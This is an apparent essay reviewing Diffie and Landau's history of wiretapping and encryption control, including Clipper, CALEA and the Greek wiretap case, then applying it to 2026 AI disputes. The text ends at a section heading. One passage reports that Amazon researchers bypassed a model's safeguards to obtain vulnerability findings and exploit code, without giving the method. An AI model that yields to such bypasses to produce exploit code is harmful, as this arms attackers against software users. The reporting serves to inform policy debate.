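# Diffie and Landau's Privacy on the Line and what the encryption fights teach about controlling AI

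## What Privacy on the Line argues

*Privacy on the Line*, by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau (2007), is a history of wiretapping in the United States and of the government's attempts to control encryption, the scrambling of a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. MIT Press published the first edition in 1998, during a political fight over whether private citizens and companies could use strong encryption. By the time the expanded edition came out in 2007, the government had mostly given up that fight. The book does not discuss controlling artificial intelligence, but other people have since applied its history to AI and drawn their own conclusions.

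Diffie and Landau were both involved in the encryption dispute. Diffie is one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, the technique that did most to set it off. When the first edition came out, he was an engineer at Sun Microsystems and Landau was a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Privacy on the Line* (1997). Big corporations wanted the restrictions on encryption lifted. Diffie and Landau describe the debate as largely "an argument among partisans", and they complain that the police, intelligence agencies and corporations all shared too few facts. By that standard they are partisans too, so their claims about the value of wiretaps need close scrutiny.

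For the 2007 edition, Diffie and Landau revised the old chapters and wrote two new ones. One covers the late 1990s and after, when the government adopted a strong new public encryption standard and relaxed its export rules. The other covers the years after the September 2001 attacks, when the dispute shifted from encryption to wiretapping equipment inside the network.

### Keys, and who makes them

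The book's introductory example has a traveller who must phone a reporter with the time and place of a secret demonstration while the police listen in. The address alone, 1st Avenue and 44th Street, can be written as 01 44. Before the trip, the two friends agreed on a random key, 55 72. The traveller adds the key to the message digit by digit, drops any carried tens, and reads out 56 16. The reporter subtracts the key in the same way and gets 01 44 back. The police learn nothing, however good their computers, because every address in the city would give 56 16 under some key. For example, 5th Avenue and 23rd Street would give it under the key 51 93.

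The friends must never use that key again. After the first demonstration, the police know its address and can subtract it from the message they overheard to recover the key. They could then decrypt a second message sent with the same key.

Two friends can agree on an encryption key before a trip, but a large network can't work that way, so for most of the twentieth century a central party made the keys and handed them out. Soviet embassies shared keys only with Moscow, so a secret message from the embassy in Washington to the one in Mexico City had to go through Moscow. Later systems automated the job, with a central facility making a fresh key for each phone call and sending it to both ends. In either case, whoever runs the centre can keep a copy of the keys. Key escrow is an arrangement in which someone holds copies of encryption keys so that the government can obtain them and read messages.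 Diffie and Landau point out that it was implicit in central key distribution long before anyone proposed it as a policy.

In the 1974–75 academic year, Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and Ralph Merkle at Berkeley, discovered public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate secretly without first sharing a secret or relying on a central maker of keys. In its best-known form, each person has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. *Privacy on the Line* credits all three men, though *Publishers Weekly* credited Diffie alone. The book adds that in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman at MIT solved a problem that Diffie and Hellman had only partly solved the year before.

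A small example shows how that partial solution works. Suppose the traveller has left without agreeing on a key. Over the tapped line, the friends settle on two numbers, 5 and 23. The traveller secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the 6th power, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, which is 8. The reporter secretly picks 15, does the same, and announces 19. Now the traveller raises 19 to the 6th power and the reporter raises 8 to the 15th. Each divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 2, because both have in effect computed 5 to the 90th power. That 2 is their key, which neither has said aloud. The police could try every possibility in minutes with numbers this small, but working back to the secret powers from numbers hundreds of digits long was far beyond the computers of the day.

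The traveller still needs to know that the reporter, not a policeman, announced 19, so networks use an authority that vouches for people's public keys. That authority holds no secret that would decrypt anyone's messages. A government that seized it could pass off false keys from then on, but could not read what people had already sent. Before public-key cryptography, a state that wanted to read encrypted traffic could go to the maker of the keys. Afterwards it had to go to users one by one, or get manufacturers to bring back a central key holder that the mathematics no longer required.

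### The law on wiretaps, and an agency with two jobs

American police had been tapping telephones since the 1890s, but Congress didn't give the practice a clear legal basis until 1968, the year after the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to bug a public phone booth. Under the 1968 act, police can tap only to investigate listed crimes. A judge must find probable cause and determine that ordinary methods have failed, look unlikely to succeed or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most thirty days unless a judge renews it. The people tapped must eventually be told, and the courts publish detailed figures every year.

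The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers surveillance of spies and international terrorists inside the United States. A special court hears the government's applications in secret, and the public learns little more than the yearly total. By 1995 the government had made more than 8,000 applications and the court had turned down none. Defenders of the act attribute this record to careful preparation, while critics say the court approves applications automatically.

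The National Security Agency (NSA), which President Truman created by secret order in 1952, does most of the listening abroad. It breaks foreign codes and also protects US government communications, two jobs that the American military had already merged after the First World War. The jobs conflict because codebreaking needs near-total secrecy and protection needs much less. When Parliament got the British government to reveal in 1927 that it had been reading Soviet messages, the Soviets changed their diplomatic codes within two weeks. A door lock, by contrast, still works when burglars know how it is made. Diffie and Landau blame the merger for the secrecy that surrounded cryptography between the 1920s and the 1960s. The jobs also conflict in a more practical way. Encryption good enough to protect an American bank will also protect a foreign ministry that buys the same product, so an agency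 with both jobs has a reason to want the bank's encryption to be a little weaker.

### The case for listening

The police argument for wiretapping, as the book presents it, rests on crimes that nobody reports. Drug buyers, gamblers and bribed officials don't call the police, and police can rarely plant an informer near the top of a syndicate. In one investigation of corruption in weapons buying, FBI agents feared that even credit checks would alert the suspects, so they pieced the conspiracy together from wiretaps and hidden microphones.

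The intelligence agencies could cite the Second World War, when reading German and Japanese messages did much to help the Allies win. Their later worry was that even breakable encryption would make it harder to find the few messages worth reading among the enormous number sent. This selection is the hardest part of the work, and encryption that takes a week to break interferes with it because the agency can't read messages as it sorts them.

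Diffie and Landau then check the police claims against the courts' figures. In 1994 about three-quarters of the wiretap and bugging orders were for drug cases. Police intercepted an average of 2,139 conversations per order, of which 373 were incriminating. Officials often cite kidnapping as an example, but police used taps or bugs in only 80 kidnapping cases between 1969 and 1994, when the country had roughly 500 kidnappings a year. They conclude that wiretaps are better at showing how a criminal organisation works than at producing evidence, and that losing them would do modest harm to policing.

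This is decent but inconclusive evidence against the grander claims. Diffie and Landau admit that the figures don't show how many convictions would have failed without the tap. The figures also leave out every wiretap under the 1978 act and everything the NSA does abroad. So their scepticism is much better founded for ordinary policing than for intelligence, where the facts that would test it are secret.

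### Why the wires matter more than the law

The concluding chapter starts from a change in how people communicate. In the eighteenth century, two people who wanted privacy could walk away from everyone else, and a king could do little to stop them. Now friends, families and firms conduct their affairs at a distance, over equipment that other people own, so governments can grant or refuse private conversation.

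Diffie and Landau accept that a government may listen with a warrant, but they deny that it has a right to understand what it hears. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restrains officers who can already break down doors and look under floorboards. It doesn't entitle them to find anything, and it doesn't forbid people to hide things. To guarantee that police can understand every call they tap, a government has to restrain citizens instead, by banning or weakening the means of hiding.

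The distinction is a good one, but the analogy with a house search makes it look stronger than it is. Police can drill a safe or dig up a garden, but they may be unable to break good encryption however hard they try, so they stand to lose more than the analogy suggests. Some democracies also do claim a right to understand. Privacy on the Line mentions a British law that requires people to hand over their keys on demand. Still, such a demand falls on a particular person, who knows about it and can contest it, while weakened encryption affects everybody before any demand is made.

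Diffie and Landau write that intentions can change far more quickly than capabilities. In one example from their history, the FBI's permission to wiretap widened without anyone having to build anything new. In 1940 President Roosevelt allowed the FBI to tap suspected spies, on condition that it keep taps to a minimum and limit them as far as possible to aliens. Six years later the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, drafted a renewal that left the condition out. The attorney general added "domestic security" as a ground, and President Truman signed, apparently without noticing the difference.

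A lack of equipment can limit surveillance even when the law does not. The American telephone system of the early 1990s could handle the 1,500 or so taps of a normal year, but not ten or a hundred times that number, even if Congress had authorized them. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone networks to be built so that they can be wiretapped. Diffie and Landau argue that, now that the capacity is in place, an act of Congress is all that is needed to allow surveillance on a far larger scale.

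Diffie and Landau base the last step of their argument on a remark from the nuclear weapons programme. In the early 1960s President Kennedy wanted tighter control over the bombs, and Don Cotter, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told his senior staff to start on the problem. They objected that they had a general direction but no detailed policies. Cotter replied, "Hardware makes policy." Diffie and Landau take this to mean that a design, once it is in use everywhere, binds people more firmly than a statute does, because replacing it costs so much more than repealing a law. If key escrow had succeeded in the 1990s and millions of escrowed devices had gone on sale, they say, the government lawyers who found grounds after 2001 for tapping international calls without warrants would also have argued for giving the NSA all the keys.

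That is a guess about something that never happened, since hardly anyone bought the devices. The Roosevelt and Truman episode makes it a reasonable guess. But the law has sometimes become stricter while the ability to tap did not change, as when the 1978 act tightened the rules after a Senate inquiry into abuses. Diffie and Landau's point is that law can restrain the use of a capability for years, but nobody should count on it to do so for decades.

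Diffie and Landau argue that a country that depends on its networks is safer with secure ones than with networks that have surveillance built in, even if the police sometimes have to work harder. They don't ask for an end to wiretapping, and they think any attempt to establish an absolute right to private conversation would fail. They also concede that encryption had spread slowly after the government relaxed its rules, and that people who had expected it to end wiretapping were "flatly wrong".

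Reviewers liked the book and did not dispute this argument. Publishers Weekly called it authoritative. Kloss, reviewing it in 1998, recommended it for the politics but warned that it made no attempt to explain modern ciphers. Parsons, reviewing the later edition, considered the technical explanation one of its strengths; Diffie and Landau had by then added an account of the new encryption standard. Both reviewers noted the book's American focus. Kloss excused it because the United States led the field, while Parsons was disappointed to find so little on how American efforts looked from abroad. This gap matters because the success of export rules depended on what foreigners could buy or make for themselves.

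As Diffie and Landau tell it, the government first tried to restrain research and publication on cryptography, using its control over atomic secrets as a model. When that failed, it tried to control products, first through official standards and then through export controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. In 1993 it proposed key escrow with the Clipper chip. In early 2000 it relaxed the export rules, and escrow faded away without anyone formally withdrawing it. These stages overlapped a good deal. Export licensing of encryption equipment was already decades old when officials used it in the late 1990s to push companies toward escrow.

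## Building in government access: the Clipper chip and CALEA

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would let any business encrypt its telephone calls. It weighed a pound, fitted into the cord between the handset and the phone, and cost $1,295. When a caller pushed the "go secure" button, two devices used public-key methods to establish a shared key and encrypt the conversation. The NSA wanted some for government use but worried about their effect on police wiretaps, so it offered AT&T a chip with key escrow. AT&T agreed to use it in some models. In April 1993 the new Clinton White House announced the chip, called Clipper, as the basis of a federal standard for encrypting phone calls.

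The Clipper chip and CALEA, the 1994 wiretapping law, were both attempts at built-in access, a way to read or control a system that its makers include because the state requires or persuades them to. The government used persuasion for Clipper and compulsion for CALEA.

### How Clipper worked

The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher whose design the government kept secret. Skipjack used 80-bit keys, while DES, the public standard at the time, used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every key would take nearly 17 million times as much work for Skipjack as for DES.

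Every chip also carried a serial number and its own permanent key, the unit key. The government planned to split the unit key into two components and give each to a different federal agency, called an escrow agent. Each component was 80 bits long, the same length as the key, and revealed nothing about the key by itself. Recovering the key required both components, much as the reporter in the earlier example needed both the message and the random key to recover the address. If the government had instead cut the key in half, an agent holding 40 bits would have had only about a trillion possibilities left to try.

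Suppose the traveller now calls the reporter on a Clipper phone:

1. The two devices agree on a fresh key for this call.
2. The traveller's chip encrypts a copy of that key under its unit key. It adds its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data, and encrypts the whole bundle under a "family key" that all Clipper chips share. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
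3. The chip sends the field ahead of the conversation. The reporter's chip tests the checksum and won't decrypt anything unless it is right.
4. Police who are tapping the line open the field with the family key and read the serial number. They take the number and their legal authorization to both escrow agents, combine the two components and recover the key to the call.

The unit key never changes, so anyone who obtains it can read every call made with that device, including calls recorded years earlier. An ordinary public-key phone, by contrast, deletes its key when the call ends. Diffie and Landau warned that the escrow agents would become an irresistible target for foreign spies, because anyone who obtained their files could read any recorded call made with these devices.

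In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had 16 bits, which allow only 65,536 values, so a user could test random access fields on his own chip until one passed. This would take 65,536 tries on average. If he sent the bogus field with his message, the other chip would accept it, but police who opened it would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. On the computer card that Blaze tested, each try took about 38 milliseconds, so 65,536 tries took around 42 minutes, and a user had a roughly even chance of succeeding within half an hour.

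The attack required a wait of about half an hour, which was impractical before each phone call but acceptable for email. A longer checksum would have stopped it. But two people determined to hide from the police could more easily encrypt their words with something else before passing them to the chip. The flaw was in the part the government had added to give itself access, not in the secret cipher, Skipjack, where critics had suspected a hidden weakness. When the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, it proved to be a respectable design, which Diffie and Landau call elegant.

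### The case for it, and the customers

The White House thought the Clipper chip could resolve a nasty conflict by giving businesses good encryption while the police kept the access that a court order already allowed them. Nelson, who worked on digital policy with Vice President Al Gore, recalls in The Hill's *Clinton, clipper and crypto* that AT&T wanted to sell its phone abroad, but the law limited exports of encryption as strong as the phone's. Clipper phones would be exempt from those limits. According to interviews in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Gore said that every other option needed unsatisfying compromises, while this one "elegantly addresses the issue".

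The obvious objection was that criminals would buy something else. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which adopted the standard in February 1994, replied that unescrowed encryption would become harder to obtain if Clipper succeeded. That is a fair answer, but it means the benefit to the police depended on a voluntary standard displacing other encryption. Many people doubted that it would stay voluntary. In September 1994 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said he would ask Congress to ban unescrowed encryption if his agents began to encounter it on their wiretaps. The White House disowned the remark, but Freeh kept repeating it.

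The problem was also slower to arrive than the FBI expected. In 1992 one of its units predicted that by 1995 encryption would leave agents with access to only 60 per cent of the communications they intercepted. Congress later required the courts to count the wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. From 2000 to 2005 police reported 129 such cases, and encryption defeated them in only one. These figures show that the emergency of 1993 was a forecast rather than an existing problem. But few people encrypted their calls in those years, so the figures are weak evidence about a time when ordinary messaging apps encrypt everything by default.

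NIST received 320 letters about the proposed standard. Two were favourable, one from Motorola and one from a Georgetown University professor. Some government agencies had no comment, and all the other letters, including several from agencies, were hostile. AT&T had sold about 17,000 of its devices by autumn 1995. The FBI had bought 9,000 of these, all Clipper models, to try to stimulate the market. Most of the others were export versions that went to Venezuela and the Middle East.

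### Why escrow failed

Diffie and Landau blame Clipper for the failure of the first secure phone aimed at a mass market. The sales figures only partly support this. AT&T also made a model with ordinary DES encryption and no escrow, and that hardly sold either, though it worked only with others of its kind. No competitor had filled the gap by 1997. Perhaps businesses just didn't want to pay $1,295 to encrypt a phone call. Nelson's explanation in The Hill is that the chip was expensive, used a lot of power and came from one small company, that few outside experts were allowed to examine the cipher, and that foreign customers couldn't tell when Washington would hand over their keys.

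The poor sales finished Clipper as a product, but the government pursued the policy behind it for years in other forms, including software escrow, private companies as key holders, and export licences for firms that promised to cooperate. To learn why the government eventually gave up, Jarvis and Martin questioned about a dozen people who had been involved, including former NSA officials, a White House adviser, and industry and privacy campaigners. They conclude that the decisive factor was industry's argument that foreigners would refuse to buy American products with built-in escrow.

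Their interviews are fairly strong evidence against the rival explanations. Free encryption software, especially Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy, was already spreading around the world, but it was so hard to use that officials largely ignored it. Several people had challenged the export rules in court as a violation of free speech, and one judge in California had ruled that computer code is speech. Yet Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the government's committee on encryption, recalled that the policy papers sent to the president never mentioned these cases as a material factor. Members of Congress kept introducing bills for and against escrow, but none passed.

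The witnesses don't all agree. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, called the court rulings the main driver, with public anger over privacy behind them. Stewart Baker, who had been the agency's chief lawyer, thought the privacy groups would have lost on their own but were formidable once Silicon Valley joined them. According to an earlier study cited by Jarvis and Martin, the White House dropped Clipper because Congress was about to end it anyway. These accounts can't settle the question, since they come from only a dozen people recalling events of 25 years before, some of whom had lobbied for the winning side. Industry's argument is still the best-supported explanation, partly because it also accounts for the behaviour of Congress, where supporters of looser rules increasingly talked about markets more than privacy.

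Baker also said that "nobody looked too closely" at whether the commercial argument was true. He thought a company might have sold escrowed products in Turkey by leaving the keys there, under the jurisdiction of Turkish courts. Other governments' reactions suggest this would have been difficult. American delegates spent a year pressing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of industrial democracies, to endorse escrow, but its 1997 guidelines did not. The Japanese delegation had asked what would stop criminals from using their own encryption. Meanwhile, German firms were selling strong encryption to the customers that American firms could not supply.

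### CALEA

Officials publicly denied that their wiretapping and encryption plans were connected. But in January 1992, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that with a wiretapping law in place "we will have a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix". The FBI proposed such a law that year, covering every telephone company and even office switchboards, but no member of Congress would sponsor it. FBI officials told the Washington Post that being unable to tap a phone had not yet caused them to bungle an investigation.

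The police did have a technical problem. A traditional tap sat on the pair of wires between the suspect's telephone and the local exchange. If the suspect forwarded his calls to another number, the exchange diverted them before they reached those wires. Freeh's count of frustrated taps kept changing. He spoke of several hundred in February 1994, reported in March that a survey had found 91, and gave Congress details of 183 in confidence in April. But Congress's auditors, who had earlier complained that the FBI was vague about its needs, confirmed that call forwarding and other new features were interfering with wiretaps.

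CALEA passed that autumn. It requires access to both a customer's calls and the data about them. The exchange usually adds the police to the suspect's calls as a silent member of a conference call, so forwarding no longer matters. Congress authorized $500 million to pay for the changes. The law exempts "information services", and a carrier has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Attorney General Janet Reno left the FBI to decide how much capacity the carriers must provide. In 1997 the FBI asked for enough to run 57,749 surveillances at once, eight times the number that police had carried out in the whole of 1993. Part of the total came from odd arithmetic, such as counting at least one surveillance for every county in the country. The FBI also included devices that only record the numbers dialled, without distinguishing them from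 full wiretaps.

At a hearing in 1994, Senator Larry Pressler asked Freeh how far the bill would reach. Freeh said it would not cover the Internet or messages between private computers. When Pressler asked whether the FBI would want those later, Freeh replied that it was "certainly a possibility". He said that if somebody used such a network to blow up the World Trade Center in ten years' time, Congress might well ask whether the police needed access to it.

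The FBI began seeking the extension in 2003. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, applied CALEA to broadband providers and to Internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one the following year. The dissenting judge wrote that the commission had apparently forgotten to read the words of the statute. Diffie and Landau had warned of a new act of Congress, but the expansion required only the FCC's interpretation of the existing one.

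They also objected on engineering grounds, having both worked on an industry study of the question. When the traveller phones the reporter from a café over the Internet, the messages that set up the call go through their two telephone services, but the voices may take a different route. The café's Internet provider carries the voices without knowing whose they are. The telephone service knows who is calling, but it may never handle the conversation and could be in another country. Tapping such a call would require the café's provider to start recording on the orders of a company it has no dealings with and no reason to trust. The services the FCC picked in 2005 work enough like ordinary telephones to avoid most of this trouble. Extending the requirement to all Internet calls would mean adding a way to trigger recording across much of the network.

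### Two tests of the objection

Police defend CALEA by arguing that Congress decided in 1968 when wiretaps are lawful, and that a change in switching equipment shouldn't reverse that decision. Diffie and Landau reply that the built-in wiretapping capability will outlast the limits on its use, and that outsiders will learn to use it against the people it was meant to protect.

Diffie and Landau's own figures give only weak support to the first half of this reply. Courts authorized 1,154 police wiretaps and bugs in 1994 and 1,773 in 2005. Orders under the 1978 intelligence act rose faster, from about 500 a year in the 1990s to 2,072 in 2005. Surveillance grew a lot, but to nowhere near the scale they feared. These totals cover only what the government reports, and eleven years is a short time to test a warning about decades. However, the limit on which networks the law covers did not hold.

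The second half was tested before the expanded edition came out. In 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of more than 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, his foreign and defence ministers, activists and journalists. According to an account quoted by the cryptographer Schneier (2006) in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, text messages were going astray on Vodafone's network, and technicians from Ericsson, which made the switches, spent weeks looking for the cause before they found software that monitored calls. Vodafone's chief executive in Greece ordered it shut down at once, which probably warned whoever was listening. Nobody had identified them when Diffie and Landau wrote.

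As Schneier explains in *More on Greek Wiretapping*, the intruders used eavesdropping code that Ericsson had put in the switches for the police. They got around its authorization checks and had it copy calls to 14 prepaid mobile phones, using the same conference-call technique that CALEA taps rely on. Vodafone had not paid for the police function, and by most accounts nobody had officially turned it on. People skilled enough to alter a telephone exchange without being noticed might have managed to write their own tapping software, so the case doesn't prove that the scandal would have been impossible without Ericsson's code. But Ericsson had already done the hardest part of the job for them, which is very close to what the critics of CALEA had predicted.

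The American case came to light in the autumn of 2024. Hackers working for the Chinese government, whom security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into several large US telephone companies. In October, The Wall Street Journal reported that they might have had access for months to the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed part of this. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that was subject to law-enforcement requests under court orders. China could use that information to learn which of its spies the FBI had noticed.

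The two agencies did not say that the hackers had used the wiretapping equipment to listen to anyone, so the parallel with Greece is incomplete. Even without CALEA, carriers would hold records of court orders, and the theft of call records would do serious harm. The intrusion does show that a foreign intelligence service could obtain information from American wiretap work by breaking into the carriers, which hold it for many investigations at once.

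The government first responded in December 2024, when its cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, which carriers can't decrypt for the police. Clipper, by contrast, had been designed to let the government decrypt calls. Also in December, Congress provided about $3 billion to finish removing Chinese equipment from small carriers' networks, and Senator Ron Wyden published a draft bill that would make the FCC set binding security rules for carriers. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA already obliged carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, and proposed requiring them to certify each year that they had a plan to do so. It withdrew both that November, by two votes to one, after a change of administration, while CALEA's requirement to build in wiretaps remained unchanged. The majority said that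 the ruling had misread the law and that carriers were improving their security voluntarily.

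## How the encryption fights are used in disputes over AI

Campaigners, lawyers, security firms and a chipmaker whose sales were at stake have cited the encryption fights in disputes over AI. These disputes concern code-breaking research, access to Anthropic's strongest models, and AI chips.

### Code-breaking research

On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Its two anonymous sources, quoted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said the agency was also considering permanent rules and had shown them to the companies. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms, and the NSA would get a first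 look at any significant discovery. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

The NSA had reason to worry because the companies had told it that they could plausibly break encryption, according to an Axios report summarised in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026). On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in existing cryptographic systems. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the government's new post-quantum standards, meant to withstand future quantum computers, were unaffected.

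Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, compares the NSA's plans with the Clipper chip. The comparison is loose because Clipper put government access into a product and left people free to study ciphers, whereas the NSA now wants to control the study itself. A closer precedent is from the early 1980s, when the agency, at the urging of its director Bobby Inman, got academics to voluntarily show it their cryptography papers before publication.

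Castro's other example fits better. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the NSA's secret influence over a federal standard for generating encryption keys, and the government's standards body then withdrew the standard. The NSA's two jobs conflict here too. If it learns of a flaw first, it can have it fixed or secretly exploit it, and outsiders may not be able to tell which it chose.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that deciding "who sees what when" was properly the government's job.

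These two positions are compatible, because the government may be entitled to decide and still be unable to keep the secret for long. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A few months' delay would still be worth having if banks and browser makers used it to replace the vulnerable encryption. Google and Mozilla have already sped up their plans.

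But the pause also stops people from checking the replacements. Castro notes that Anthropic's research had raised questions about the safety margins of some lattice-based cryptography, which several post-quantum standards use. It seems unwise to move the whole economy to new encryption while the best American tools for testing it can't be used, unless the NSA can do the testing itself. A clearance rule would also exclude many of the companies' foreign experts, and some could lose access to their own work.

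A binding rule would raise a First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A flaw in the encryption that protects banks is more likely than most research to meet that standard, but the companies' own assurance that there is no immediate threat would weaken the government's case. As long as the companies comply voluntarily, a court may never have to decide whether a binding rule is constitutional.

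### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The ban included the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

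The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the result a working cyberweapon. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* recounts that a senior official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

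Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts also urged the government to lift the restrictions. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

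The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a particular company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had often sent such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

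Lawyers disagreed about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under the department's rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

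The government's best answer points to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had complained that Chinese laboratories were doing this. But the rules exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of control, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible, partly because the government might treat a dangerous answer as controlled technology in its own right. But he also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, asked a federal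 court on 23 June to vacate the order.

The government gave way a week later, lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. It had already let a set of American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government early access to test important new models, prompt reports of serious ways around its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, and some continued earlier work, so it is hard to tell which the government had demanded.

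### Why PGP is a poor guide to a hosted model

Security companies quickly brought up Philip Zimmermann and his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Corgea recalled that Zimmermann spent three years under criminal investigation after the program spread abroad on the Internet. In *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026), LMG Security concluded that a ban moves a capability elsewhere without eliminating it, and that AI's ability to find software flaws, like the mathematics of encryption, is "already global".

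Nobody could have recalled PGP, because every user had a copy. Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and its weights never left them, so a single letter to the company was enough to end everyone's access. In this way the model resembles encryption before public-key cryptography, when a government could go to whoever made the keys.

Switching off one model is far from enough to deny its abilities to an enemy. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download the day after the order. They treat the timing as a deliberate response. But Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the release shows that alternatives already existed, not that the ban created them. It doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 matched Fable 5 at finding software flaws.

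The damage to trust is easier to see. The order cut off security teams that were using the models for defence, and foreigners with no connection to the alleged threat. Al Carns, a British MP and former defence minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off the technology while British hospitals were piloting it. American companies made the same argument against key escrow, but they were guessing about future customers, and this time customers had already lost the service.

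### Are model weights speech?

EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as the old encryption controls. It had represented Daniel Bernstein, the mathematics student who won a court ruling that those controls violated his right to publish his encryption program.

The appeals court that heard Daniel Bernstein's case in 1999 held that source code, the text programmers write, was protected speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. It expressly declined to rule on object code. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Two other appeals courts have since accepted that source code can be speech, but one of them still upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

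Model weights look much more like object code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they instruct a machine and that even a skilled engineer can't read them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr to show why conveying information about themselves isn't enough to make weights speech. Handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't turn padlocks into speech. Mark and Scher agree about weights, though they expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct.

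The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the government in 2024 that courts might find that export controls on publishing model weights restrict speech and hinder scientific dialogue. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models. Bartholdi's *AI + 1A* (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's limits.

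Bernstein's reasoning probably doesn't cover weights, since it depended on people reading the code. Bartholdi's argument is more promising, but it mainly protects what a model produces and a company's decisions about it. Rozenshtein concedes that the government couldn't ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code, and that a limit on weights that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights. The speech argument may therefore work better against something like the Fable order, which cut people off from a model's answers, than against a ban on publishing weights that left similar models available online.

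### Chips, smuggling and the Clipper comparison

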